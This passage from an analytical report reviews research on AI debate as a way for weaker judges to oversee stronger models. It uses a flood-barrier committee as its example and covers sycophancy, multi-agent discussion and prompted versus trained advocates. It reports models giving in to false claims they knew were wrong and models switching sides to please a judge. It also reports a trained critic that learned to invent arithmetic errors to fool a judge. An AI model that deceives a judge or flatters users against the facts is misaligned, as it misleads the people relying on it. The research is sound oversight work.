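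Irving and colleagues had some informal evidence from people that honest positions are easier to defend. They built a website where two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The debaters argue in ordinary language, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice truthfully says that a small green area is the cat's eye, Bob, who has to defend "dog", might say it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also show green just above or below. Each lie has to fit the facts around it, and eventually Bob can't find one that does. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game. But they give no figures, and the photograph plainly settles whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

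Later researchers tested the claim with questions whose answers they knew. If one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, the judge's accuracy is also the honest side's win rate. An accuracy of 80 per cent means little if the judge would have done as well without the debate, so researchers compare it with the judge's accuracy before the debate, when shown only the answers, or in consultancy, where a single debater argues unopposed.

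### Who chooses the sides

In the 2018 game, "No one is forced to lie", because Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the same one. A lawyer or a competitive debater has to argue for whichever side they get. Irving and colleagues don't want to reward a debater for fooling the judge, partly because that would train it to deceive.

If the committee's staff tell assistant A to argue for the flood barrier and assistant B to argue against it, one of them may have to defend the worse case. The staff also lose information by assigning sides, because the assistants will then disagree however one-sided the evidence is. If both assistants opposed the barrier when asked separately, the members would learn something from their agreement.

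An assistant with an assigned side also cannot answer that nobody knows, though for the flood barrier "the records are too short to tell" may well be the right answer. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge has to be strict about claims of ignorance, because debate would be useless if a debater could always win by making one.

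Most experimenters, including Irving and colleagues, assign debaters their sides. They know the correct answer and want to find out whether the judge can be misled, so one debater has to try to mislead it. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and training towards optimal play should produce honest debaters. A committee that assigns sides also makes someone argue for a wrong answer, but it doesn't know which answer is wrong.

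Models already trained as assistants may also tend to avoid arguing for false claims. When Carro and colleagues staged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026, they instructed each copy to keep to a line of argument that fitted its side, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and defend it in different words. A committee that omits this instruction might read a debate in which the two sides hardly disagree.

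Letting the assistants choose creates a different problem, which Elasky and Nakasako (2026) describe in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks*. Each debater wrote its own solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle and argued for it. The judge, a smaller model, could accept both solutions, one or neither. On the programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, both solutions were right in 82 per cent of rounds. When both were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right only 11 per cent of the time. When the same models argued for their solutions without replying to each other, the figure was 62 per cent.

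Elasky and Nakasako think that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Committee members could easily make the same mistake if a barrier and a dredging programme were both a waste of money. The judge, GPT-5-nano, was a small model even when it was new, and people may be more sceptical. Still, the members need to know that they can reject both.

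### Reading-comprehension studies from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments with language, which Carro and colleagues review, mostly used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one and two turns didn't make human judges more accurate when the judges lacked full access to the text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge but let the debaters read and use it, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues also hid the text and used language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimising the arguments for persuasiveness helped further.

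An earlier paper by Kenton and colleagues, also from 2024, covered mathematics, coding and logic as well, and included tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate didn't reliably do better than letting the judge answer alone. It could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

Much of the difference seems to come from hiding the text from the judge. A judge who can't see a story learns a lot from a debater that quotes the decisive sentence, whether or not lies are hard to defend. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the gains therefore came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. The same may be true of the gains that Arnesen and colleagues got from training,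 since their judge also saw only quotations.

The flood-barrier committee is somewhere in between. Its members can open the hydrologists' reports, but few will read several hundred pages. An assistant that quotes the right page would help them as debaters helped Khan's judges, but only if the staff check that the quotation is genuine.

The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it is. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in the studies by Michael, Khan and Kenton were less accurate with consultancy when the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. In consultancies between people, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions a further weakness in one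 earlier study, where the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time.

If a judge believes the consultant 90 per cent of the time regardless of the facts, and the consultant is right half the time, the judge will be right only 50 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). But a real assistant isn't told to be wrong half the time. If it gives its own answer and is right on 80 per cent of such questions, an official who always believes it will also be right 80 per cent of the time. Debate is worth using only if it does better than that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that Kenton and colleagues included a comparison closer to this in 2024, with versions of consultancy and debate in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, chose its own answer.

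### People judging current models

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested human judges with much stronger debaters. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were members of the public, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misjudge a statement about how America regulated them.

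The judges picked the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. In a separate group that talked to a single consultant instead, people became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. This should worry officials who consult one chatbot.

The gain from debate is evidence that untrained debaters can help people, but it is easy to overrate. The debate group started below chance, so part of its improvement may be a return towards the average, and its final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. Asking an AI system directly would have worked much better. Before seeing any debate, five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges picked the true statement about 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 could presumably have given most of the correct answers too, but one copy was instructed to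 argue against them.

Debate still has a use, because it is meant for cases where people can't simply trust the answer. But if a committee has no particular reason to suspect its assistants, the answers the assistants choose themselves may be more accurate than the verdict the members reach after a debate with assigned sides.

AI judges gained less from the debates. With no beliefs planted in its prompt, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, but the other four commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Having a model read the transcript and report the winner may therefore give a worse answer than asking the same model the original question.

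When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate, weighting each verdict by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Judges were right 61 per cent of the time overall, but 74 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. A committee could have each member record a verdict and a level of confidence before any discussion, then weight the verdicts by confidence.

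### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives the most detailed evidence on how debate helps. In its experiments, one copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the task, the solution and all the arguments, then judged whether the solution was right. Debate was compared with consultancy, in which the first copy defended its solution and there was no critic. Neither copy had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so this is a fairer comparison than one in which the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

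The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The F1 score for each kind combines the share of those solutions that the judge identified with the share of its "right" or "wrong" verdicts that were correct. A judge that accepts everything scores badly because it identifies none of the wrong solutions.

| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in percentage points |
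|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the first three pairs, but not the last two, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those three pairs improved mostly because their rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Their rate of rejecting right solutions stayed roughly the same.

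*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case where the critic changed the outcome. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram with one root, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected *s* as impossible only if it was smaller than *n*, the number of points in the tree. But the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has size *n* and each of the remaining *n* − 1 points counts as 1. With three points the minimum is 5, yet the program treated a sum of 3 as possible.

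Without the critic, the judge worked through the examples in the task, found no error and accepted the program. The critic named the correct minimum and gave a case that failed. The judge could check both in a few steps, without having to understand the whole program or write a better one, and it changed its verdict.

The same kind of criticism was wasted in a second case. The critic pointed out that a program worked for every input except zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of tests and wrote that the program contained a special rule for zero, which it did not. The judge had weighed the critic's objection as an opinion instead of checking it against the code. When a critic was present, this judge did its own checking in only 16 to 31 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with 67 to 82 per cent without one.

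These two conditions are useful for a committee because neither involves training. The critic has to know more than the members do, and the members have to check what it says. The evidence covers only five pairs of models and two kinds of task, and Elasky and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis, but it at least fits the earlier results. In Elasky and Nakasako's study of smaller models, the judge's verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Compared with showing the judge only the solutions, a debate between two proposers changed 21 per cent of the verdicts, and about three-quarters of those changes were for the worse.

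Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the 2026 experiments with stronger models. When the researchers kept only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the three judges that had benefited from debate did just as well and gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The committee's three rounds of rebuttal may therefore add little.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

An official could also improve the arguments without training anyone by using best-of-N, which keeps the most convincing of many. If a model has written *N* arguments and *r* is an argument's rank, from 1 for the least convincing to *N* for the most, the chance that it comes out on top of *n* random draws from the pool is

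(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

If the debater draws once from a pool of 50 arguments, the most convincing one has a 2 per cent chance of being used. If it draws ten times and uses the most convincing result, that chance rises to 18 per cent, and the weakest arguments are almost never used. Increasing *n*, the number of draws, therefore selects more strongly for arguments that convince the judge, much as training would, but leaves the debater's weights unchanged.

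Elasky and Nakasako tried this selection with four samples of each speech. On the visual puzzles, when GPT-5-mini defended one solution against a critic, the judge's accuracy rose from 72.6 to 80.1 per cent. With consultancy, it fell from 78.0 to 75.0 per cent. Of the 16 conditions, this was the only one in which debate did better. On the programming tasks, where the debaters were usually right already, consultancy gained slightly more from the selection than debate did.

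Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N on both whole solutions and critiques. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model scored every pair. The researchers could then calculate how often the proposer's chosen solution would be right if the critic also chose its most damaging critique. The full version, with 20 rebuttals to each critique, took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question.

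On one set of programming problems, choosing solutions to please the judge without a critic present led the judge to approve more solutions, but fewer of them were right. Adding a critic removed this effect, but choosing the critic's best critique instead of a random one made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. The experiment covered only 28 questions, and the group says it can't tell whether better criticism is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Its debaters also had to answer without their usual private reasoning, so critics often raised several mistaken objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

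An ordinary prompt produced a critic about as useful as an optimised one, which is mildly good news for a staged debate. But the result may not extend to a proposer that has learned over thousands of debates how to get past such a critic.

### Arguing for what the model believes

In all these experiments, the researchers could check which answers were correct. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when researchers can't. They point out that a lie is something the speaker believes to be false. A debater that believes a wrong answer therefore isn't lying, and may defend it as well as an honest debater defends a correct one.

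Carro and colleagues used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. To find out what a model believed, they asked it each question five times, took its most common answer and dropped questions where rewording changed the answer. Four models then debated each other, with a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the central claim.

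A simpler explanation is that the judge's prior beliefs may have resembled the debaters'. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, almost regardless of which models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs mattered a great deal. If those beliefs were similar to the debaters', the debaters would win more often with positions they believed in, even if sincerity made no difference. A committee whose members have different leanings from the models might not show this effect at all.

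However, when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing who wrote them or why, it rated those that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Models also cited more evidence for positions they didn't hold. An assistant told to defend the barrier, contrary to its own assessment, may therefore write the more impressive argument.

Carro and colleagues also let the models choose their sides after describing a judge who was likely to disagree with them. The models often abandoned their own position for the judge's, but they rarely abandoned it when they had no information about the judge. So models don't always choose the honest side when they are free to choose. The committee's staff can reduce this risk by asking each assistant for its recommendation without saying what the chair or the governing party thinks.

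### A debate or a second opinion

A staged debate can help a judge even if the debaters don't play optimally or reach an equilibrium. The judges of Claude Opus 4.5's debates improved although nobody had trained the model to win debates, and three of the five weaker AI judges improved when they had a critic. An official can therefore find a debate between two assistants worth reading without accepting the 2018 argument.

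But any competent second opinion might have provided much of the gain. In the programming and logic experiments, the benefit came from one independent look at the solution, before any back-and-forth. Later rounds added nothing, as with the trained debaters of Arnesen and colleagues, so these experiments provide little evidence that a lie becomes harder to sustain as an opponent keeps attacking it.

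The second assistant has to look for mistakes in the first assistant's answer rather than write another essay. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant on the programming tasks, so that the judge read just as much text, the judge did no better than with a single consultant.

Some evidence still favours a longer exchange. In the Arcadia experiment, adding a rebuttal made solutions more accurate on the programming problems and visual puzzles but worse on formal mathematics. Carro and colleagues didn't test whether their human judges would have done as well after a single round. In most of these experiments, debaters had no reason to mislead the judge except an instruction to defend a false statement. An assistant that has learned to protect its vendor may answer the first objection with a clever excuse that only a second objection would expose. Nobody has tested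 this with a judge who needed the answer for a real decision.

### Questions without an answer key

A committee's questions mix forecasts, disputed studies and values, and often nobody will ever know whether the answer was right. A committee rarely has to decide which of two statements about a story is true. Irving and colleagues expected readers to accept that debate might work for questions about cats and dogs but still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their results carry over to tasks where correctness is hard to define.

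The decision about the flood barrier contains claims of several kinds. The figures here are invented.

| Claim | What the assistants' debate can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier will cost €300 million | Find missing items and compare the estimate with the final bills for similar barriers | Whether this project will overrun |
| The sea has risen above four metres twice in 80 years | Direct members to the tide-gauge record | Nothing, if the record is sound |
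| Such a flood has a 2 per cent chance each year | Expose errors in the calculation | Whether the true figure is 1 or 2 per cent |
| The barrier will damage the salt marsh | Name studies that the other side left out | How much weight to give studies that conflict |
| The town's safety is worth the money | Show what value each side has assumed | What the value should be |

Cost and past floods are good subjects for debate. If one assistant leaves out the pumping station or invents a third flood, the other can point out the mistake, and a clerk can check it in an afternoon. Similarly, the objection about the tree used a small, checkable point to undermine a large, complicated answer.

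Flood risk is much harder to settle, though it looks just as factual. Suppose the record shows exactly two four-metre floods in 80 years. Assistant A puts the yearly chance of such a flood at 2 per cent, and assistant B puts it at 1 per cent. If the years are independent, the chance of exactly two floods in 80 years is about 26 per cent on A's figure and 14 per cent on B's, so the record favours A, but by less than two to one. If a flood would cost €1 billion, the expected damage is €20 million a year on A's figure and €10 million on B's. A barrier that costs €15 million a year to build and run is worth it on A's figure but not on B's. Both assistants can quote the record accurately, make no mistakes and still disagree about the barrier, because 80 years of data is too little to decide between them.

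Members may then give the win to whichever assistant sounds more certain. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. If A had to attach a range to its 2 per cent, B could object that the range was too narrow, and the members would at least be arguing about how certain the estimate is.

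A policy case is also usually cumulative. A might offer six modest reasons to build the barrier, and B might refute one of them. In the 2018 game, refuting a single argument is enough to win, because this keeps a debate short and stops a debater from hiding a bad argument among good ones. But if the six reasons support the barrier independently, losing one should only weaken the case a little. The members have to know whether A's recommendation depends on the reason B refuted, and they can't learn that from a verdict on who won the exchange.

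Disagreements about values differ, because there may be no lie to refute. Suppose A and B agree on every forecast, but A uses €5 million as the value of preventing a death and B uses €2 million. B can show the members that A's recommendation depends on the higher figure, which they might have missed in a long report. But neither assistant can refute the other's figure as it could a false count of floods. The members have to choose a figure themselves, and the better debater could make that choice look like a question of fact.

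## Debaters trained for approval and helpfulness

The fourth premise is that debate training has shaped the debaters, so each argues with the habits that won earlier debates. The vendors of assistants A and B instead mostly rewarded replies that users and raters liked, so the assistants will argue about the flood barrier with the habits that earned them good ratings.

### How ratings shape an assistant

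A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and turns it into an assistant in roughly four steps:

1. The developer trains the model on examples of good replies.
2. The model writes two or more replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person, or another AI model that follows written guidelines.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each reply a score.
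4. Reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to write replies with high scores.

Some companies vary this recipe by letting an AI judge rate the replies directly, as in the DeepMind baseline without Bob, and some add rewards for correct mathematics or working code. Advice about a flood barrier has no answer key, so its reward depends on what a rater prefers.

In the usual formula, if two replies have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, a rater prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Separate reasons for preferring a reply add to its score and so multiply its odds. Suppose that raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60 per cent of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and that, when they can check the facts, they pick a correct reply over a wrong one 75 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 1). If one reply is correct but contradicts the user, and the other is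 wrong but agrees, the odds that raters pick the correct one are then 3/1.5, or 2 to 1.

Suppose raters can hardly check the replies to another question about sediment, so they pick the correct one only 55 per cent of the time. If the correct reply is unwelcome, its odds fall to 1.22/1.5, and it wins only 45 per cent of the time. Training then pushes the assistant slightly towards the wrong answer. The figures are invented, but they show how a mild preference for agreement can determine which answer training favours when raters know little about the subject.

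Researchers differ on how much this training contributes to sycophancy. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, call sycophancy largely an artefact of learning from human feedback, which they say penalises confrontation and dissent. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe such training only as a potential cause. Developers can also train models against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers the withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 and a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy.

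Of the four habits in this table, agreement has the most evidence. The other three are inferences from what a rater sees when comparing single replies.

| Habit | Why a rater may like it | What debate training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | It confirms what the rater already thinks | Disputing whatever the judge might be brought to doubt |
| Hedging | A cautious reply is seldom plainly wrong | As much confidence as the opponent can't successfully attack |
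| Conceding gracefully | A user who corrects an assistant wants it to accept the correction | Conceding only what costs nothing |
| Presenting both sides | It looks fair and offends few people | Leading with the flaw that decides the case |

Suppose assistant A bases its case for the barrier on readings from a tide gauge in the wrong estuary. An opponent trained to win would point out the error first and return to it in every round. An opponent trained on ratings might thank A for a thoughtful analysis, list five considerations on each side and mention the gauge fourth. Every sentence could be true, and a user who wanted an overview might rate the reply highly, but members who read quickly could miss the one fact that should settle the debate.

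### Deference to the official

When a committee stages a debate between two AI assistants, its members both ask the question and decide who wins. Debate training would still reward a debater for pleasing them, but it would also give the opponent a reason to point out when the debater had offered flattery instead of a fact. Without that training, two assistants that both seek the committee's approval may soften the same unwelcome point, so neither raises it clearly.

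In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how long current assistants hold a correct position against a user who is wrong. They asked each model 100 questions that assumed a false factual claim and 100 that assumed a stereotype. Another language model played the user, rejecting every correction and answering each reply with a new one-sentence argument for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse only when the assistant stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

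| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model where the first reply already lacked the correct fact, so those cases show ignorance rather than deference. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and a human annotator who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88.

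In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and held to this for several turns, but gave in at the twelfth. In its private reasoning for that turn, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, then left the correction out of its reply. When models gave in to a false claim and their reasoning was available, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83 per cent of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50 per cent for Claude. A reasoning trace isn't a complete record of how a model arrives at its reply, but ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the cases where the correct fact appeared.

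The models resisted pressure to endorse stereotypes better than pressure to accept false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because harmlessness training penalises a model for endorsing a stereotype, while no comparable reward teaches it to defend a fact against a stubborn user. If they are right, their results support the fourth premise's general idea that a model under pressure defends what training rewarded it for defending. They also tried to test the role of training more directly, using a version of the small model Olmo 3 from before its assistant training, but it often just repeated one reply, so its apparent firmness meant little.

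The assistant's position weakened most often when the user appealed to emotion, in 44 per cent of those turns, compared with 20 per cent for appeals to logic (usually bad ones) and 22 per cent for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when an assistant was already wavering. But Tang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm made them more likely to endorse users' mistaken beliefs, particularly when users expressed emotion. A member whose constituents lost their homes in the last flood may get a gentler answer about the barrier than a member who asks about its cost.

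Few members would argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so the five-turn results better reflect a committee hearing. Those results depend heavily on how the user argues. DeepSeek collapsed on 20 per cent of the false facts within five turns when the user followed a fixed script of objections, and on 50 per cent when the user adapted to its replies.

How users access a model may also affect its sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, once through the public chat page and once through the programming interface that other software uses. It also used matched pairs of prompts about personal conflicts to test whether a model sides with whoever tells the story. A committee that uses assistants through a parliament's own platform therefore can't rely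 on sycophancy scores from the public chat page.

### Deference to the other assistant

The opponent in a staged debate is also an adaptive, well-read challenger that never gives up. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 played the simulated user. When they replaced it with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek's collapse rate on false facts after 25 turns fell from 92 to 75 per cent. A committee's staff might create a similar situation without noticing, because the easiest way to show assistant A the rebuttal from assistant B is to paste it into a message to A. The rebuttal then appears where A normally reads what its user wants.

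Most of the direct evidence on how models respond to each other comes from a procedure called multi-agent debate. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers, and answer again. The group's final answer is usually the one most models gave. Unlike debate as proposed in 2018, this procedure has no winner or loser.

Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave them two rounds of discussion, and compared their accuracy afterwards with that of a vote on their first answers. On commonsense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. It lowered accuracy for seven of the ten groups on a general knowledge test and raised it for six on school mathematics. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The largest fall, from 40 to 28 per cent on the knowledge test, was in a group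 of one Llama and two weaker Mistral models.

When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model had given the same answer. In a debate between two assistants that disagree, each starts as the only one giving its answer.

Larger models had the same trouble. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran five-round discussions between copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how often the group failed to end in agreement on the right answer when at least one model had started with it and another had started with a wrong one. For two Llamas on commonsense questions, the failure rate was 86 per cent, which includes pairs that still disagreed at the end as well as those that agreed on a wrong answer. Because the two copies usually agreed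 to begin with, overall accuracy fell only from 85.0 per cent for a single Llama to 83.7 per cent for the pair.

Yao and colleagues then added a judge, which brings the procedure closer to a staged debate. The failure rate for the two Llamas fell to 41 per cent, and accuracy recovered to 85.3 per cent. On a harder general test, a judged discussion between Qwen and Llama reached 72.3 per cent, while the better of the two alone reached 66.5 per cent. When exactly one debater started out right, though, the final answer was wrong in 36 to 46 per cent of cases across all the judged pairs, compared with 50 per cent for choosing between the two answers at random.

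They attribute the failures to sycophancy because another model, GPT-5-mini, tended to rate models as more sycophantic the more often they abandoned right answers, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of that correlation may come from the measurement. The instructions to GPT-5-mini defined sycophancy partly as changing a response to match others without independent reasoning, so dropping a right answer could itself raise a model's sycophancy score.

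#### When a change of answer is not deference

Bertalanič and Fortuna separated deference from other reasons for giving up a right answer. They had teams of ten identical copies of a model with seven or eight billion parameters answer hard arithmetic problems and exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting over three rounds. For comparison, other teams revised their answers with the same prompts, but their members never saw one another's answers.

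| Model and task | Accuracy when revising alone | Accuracy after discussion | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 61.0% | 58.8% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 48.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 41.0% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam | 66.7% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam | 65.3% | 62.0% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
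| Llama-3.1-8B, exam | 47.7% | 45.0% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Discussion used two to three times as much text as revising alone and never did better, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The most dramatic figure, Ministral's 70 per cent, doesn't seem to reflect deference. On arithmetic, that model adopted the team's most common answer only 27 per cent of the time, and its copies agreed with each other less after discussion than when they worked alone. Reading nine other calculations apparently disrupted its own. On the exam questions, however, all three models moved to the most common answer 70 to 86 per cent of the time. Conformity didn't require many other answers. On arithmetic, Qwen conformed 69 per cent of the time after reading two other answers and 73 per cent after reading nine.

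In another comparison, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems instead. Qwen then got 63.2 per cent of the arithmetic right, compared with 58.8 per cent after reading its peers' work on the same problem. Some of the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic, but the peers' arguments evidently added little.

Other evidence is more favorable to discussion. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), models that discussed questions with a partner were more accurate than single models in 19 of 21 settings, by about seven per cent on average. But discussion beat letting a model reflect on its own answer in only nine settings. When a judge model settled the final answer, discussion beat reflection in 20. As in Yao and colleagues' experiments, the discussions did better when the debaters didn't have to reach agreement by themselves.

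The mix of models on a judging panel can also matter. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI models discuss a debate, outvoted judges that were initially right abandoned their answers more often than those that were initially wrong corrected theirs. This happened even when the correct judges had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

#### Looking for a joint answer

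The committee can't use these experiments to estimate how often its assistants will give way, because in most of them giving way is part of the task. Wynn and colleagues show each model the other answers "as additional advice" and ask for an updated one, so a model that switches to a worse answer has still followed the prompt. It wasn't asked to defend a position and had nothing to gain by beating another model. Several of the models in these experiments are also small, and most were already old by 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusion to unguided teams of identical small models.

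In a debate with assigned sides, assistant B can't switch to supporting the barrier, but it can still concede each point that matters. If A replies that the tide gauge is close enough, B might accept this as a fair clarification and move on to silt. B would still oppose the barrier at the end of the debate, so counting changed answers would not reveal these concessions.

### Telling each assistant to win

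A defender of staged debates can easily reply that the staff could tell each assistant that it is an advocate, that the other side is its opponent and that it must not concede. An assistant trained to be helpful should then attack, because its user wants it to. On this view, seeking approval doesn't conflict with opposing the other side, because the official approves of that opposition.

The reply is partly right, because a prompt can change which side an assistant takes and whether it admits defeat. Carro and colleagues used a prompt that forbade their debaters to concede, and the two copies of Claude argued opposite sides throughout. But experiments on discussion suggest that a prompt has less effect on how well the assistant resists a bad argument.

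Wynn and colleagues tried to create an incentive through the prompt. They told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The idea came from political science, where small payments for correct answers make people's replies to factual questions less partisan. The models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Unlike survey respondents, who are actually paid, the models were only told about a payoff, and no algorithm changed their weights when they answered correctly. The prompt also promised a payoff for being right rather than for winning, so this is an imperfect test of an instruction to win.

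Yao and colleagues varied personality instead, using eight prompts that ranged from a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first to a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree. They tested every combination for two debaters. Accuracy differed by at most 5.9 percentage points between the best and worst combinations. For Qwen and Llama on commonsense questions, accuracy was 81.0 per cent without a personality prompt, 82.1 per cent with two troublemakers and 79.0 per cent with the worst combination. The better model scored 85.5 per cent on its own, so the troublemaker prompts recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost in discussion.

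In the three-weight payoff model, an instruction to win may raise the weight on winning for the length of a conversation, but the weights that training put on approval and the vendor's interests remain. It is unclear how long the instruction's effect lasts. Tang and colleagues found that positions eroded with every few turns, but their assistants had no instructions about how to handle disagreement. An assistant with firm instructions might hold its position for longer, or the instructions might lose their effect as opposing arguments accumulate.

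#### An advocate by instruction and an advocate by training

Kenton and colleagues come closest to measuring what training adds, because Bob began their DeepMind experiment as a prompted critic and ended it as a trained one. Bob conceded less by the end, but this is hard to interpret because he was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions. His early concessions may have come from obedience rather than timidity. Training led to the same behaviour under the more combative prompt, where he was instructed never to endorse a solution and, if he found no mistake, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking.

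A third prompt told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, whichever that was. At first he was vague and pedantic. After training with the weakened judge, he invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed him. The prompt gave Bob the aim of misleading the judge, but he learned how to do it by practicing against a judge.

Kenton and colleagues' poor results with critics that didn't learn don't necessarily count against prompted advocates in general. Alice was learning throughout those runs and could find out what a fixed critic missed, whereas both A and B are fixed in the committee's debate.

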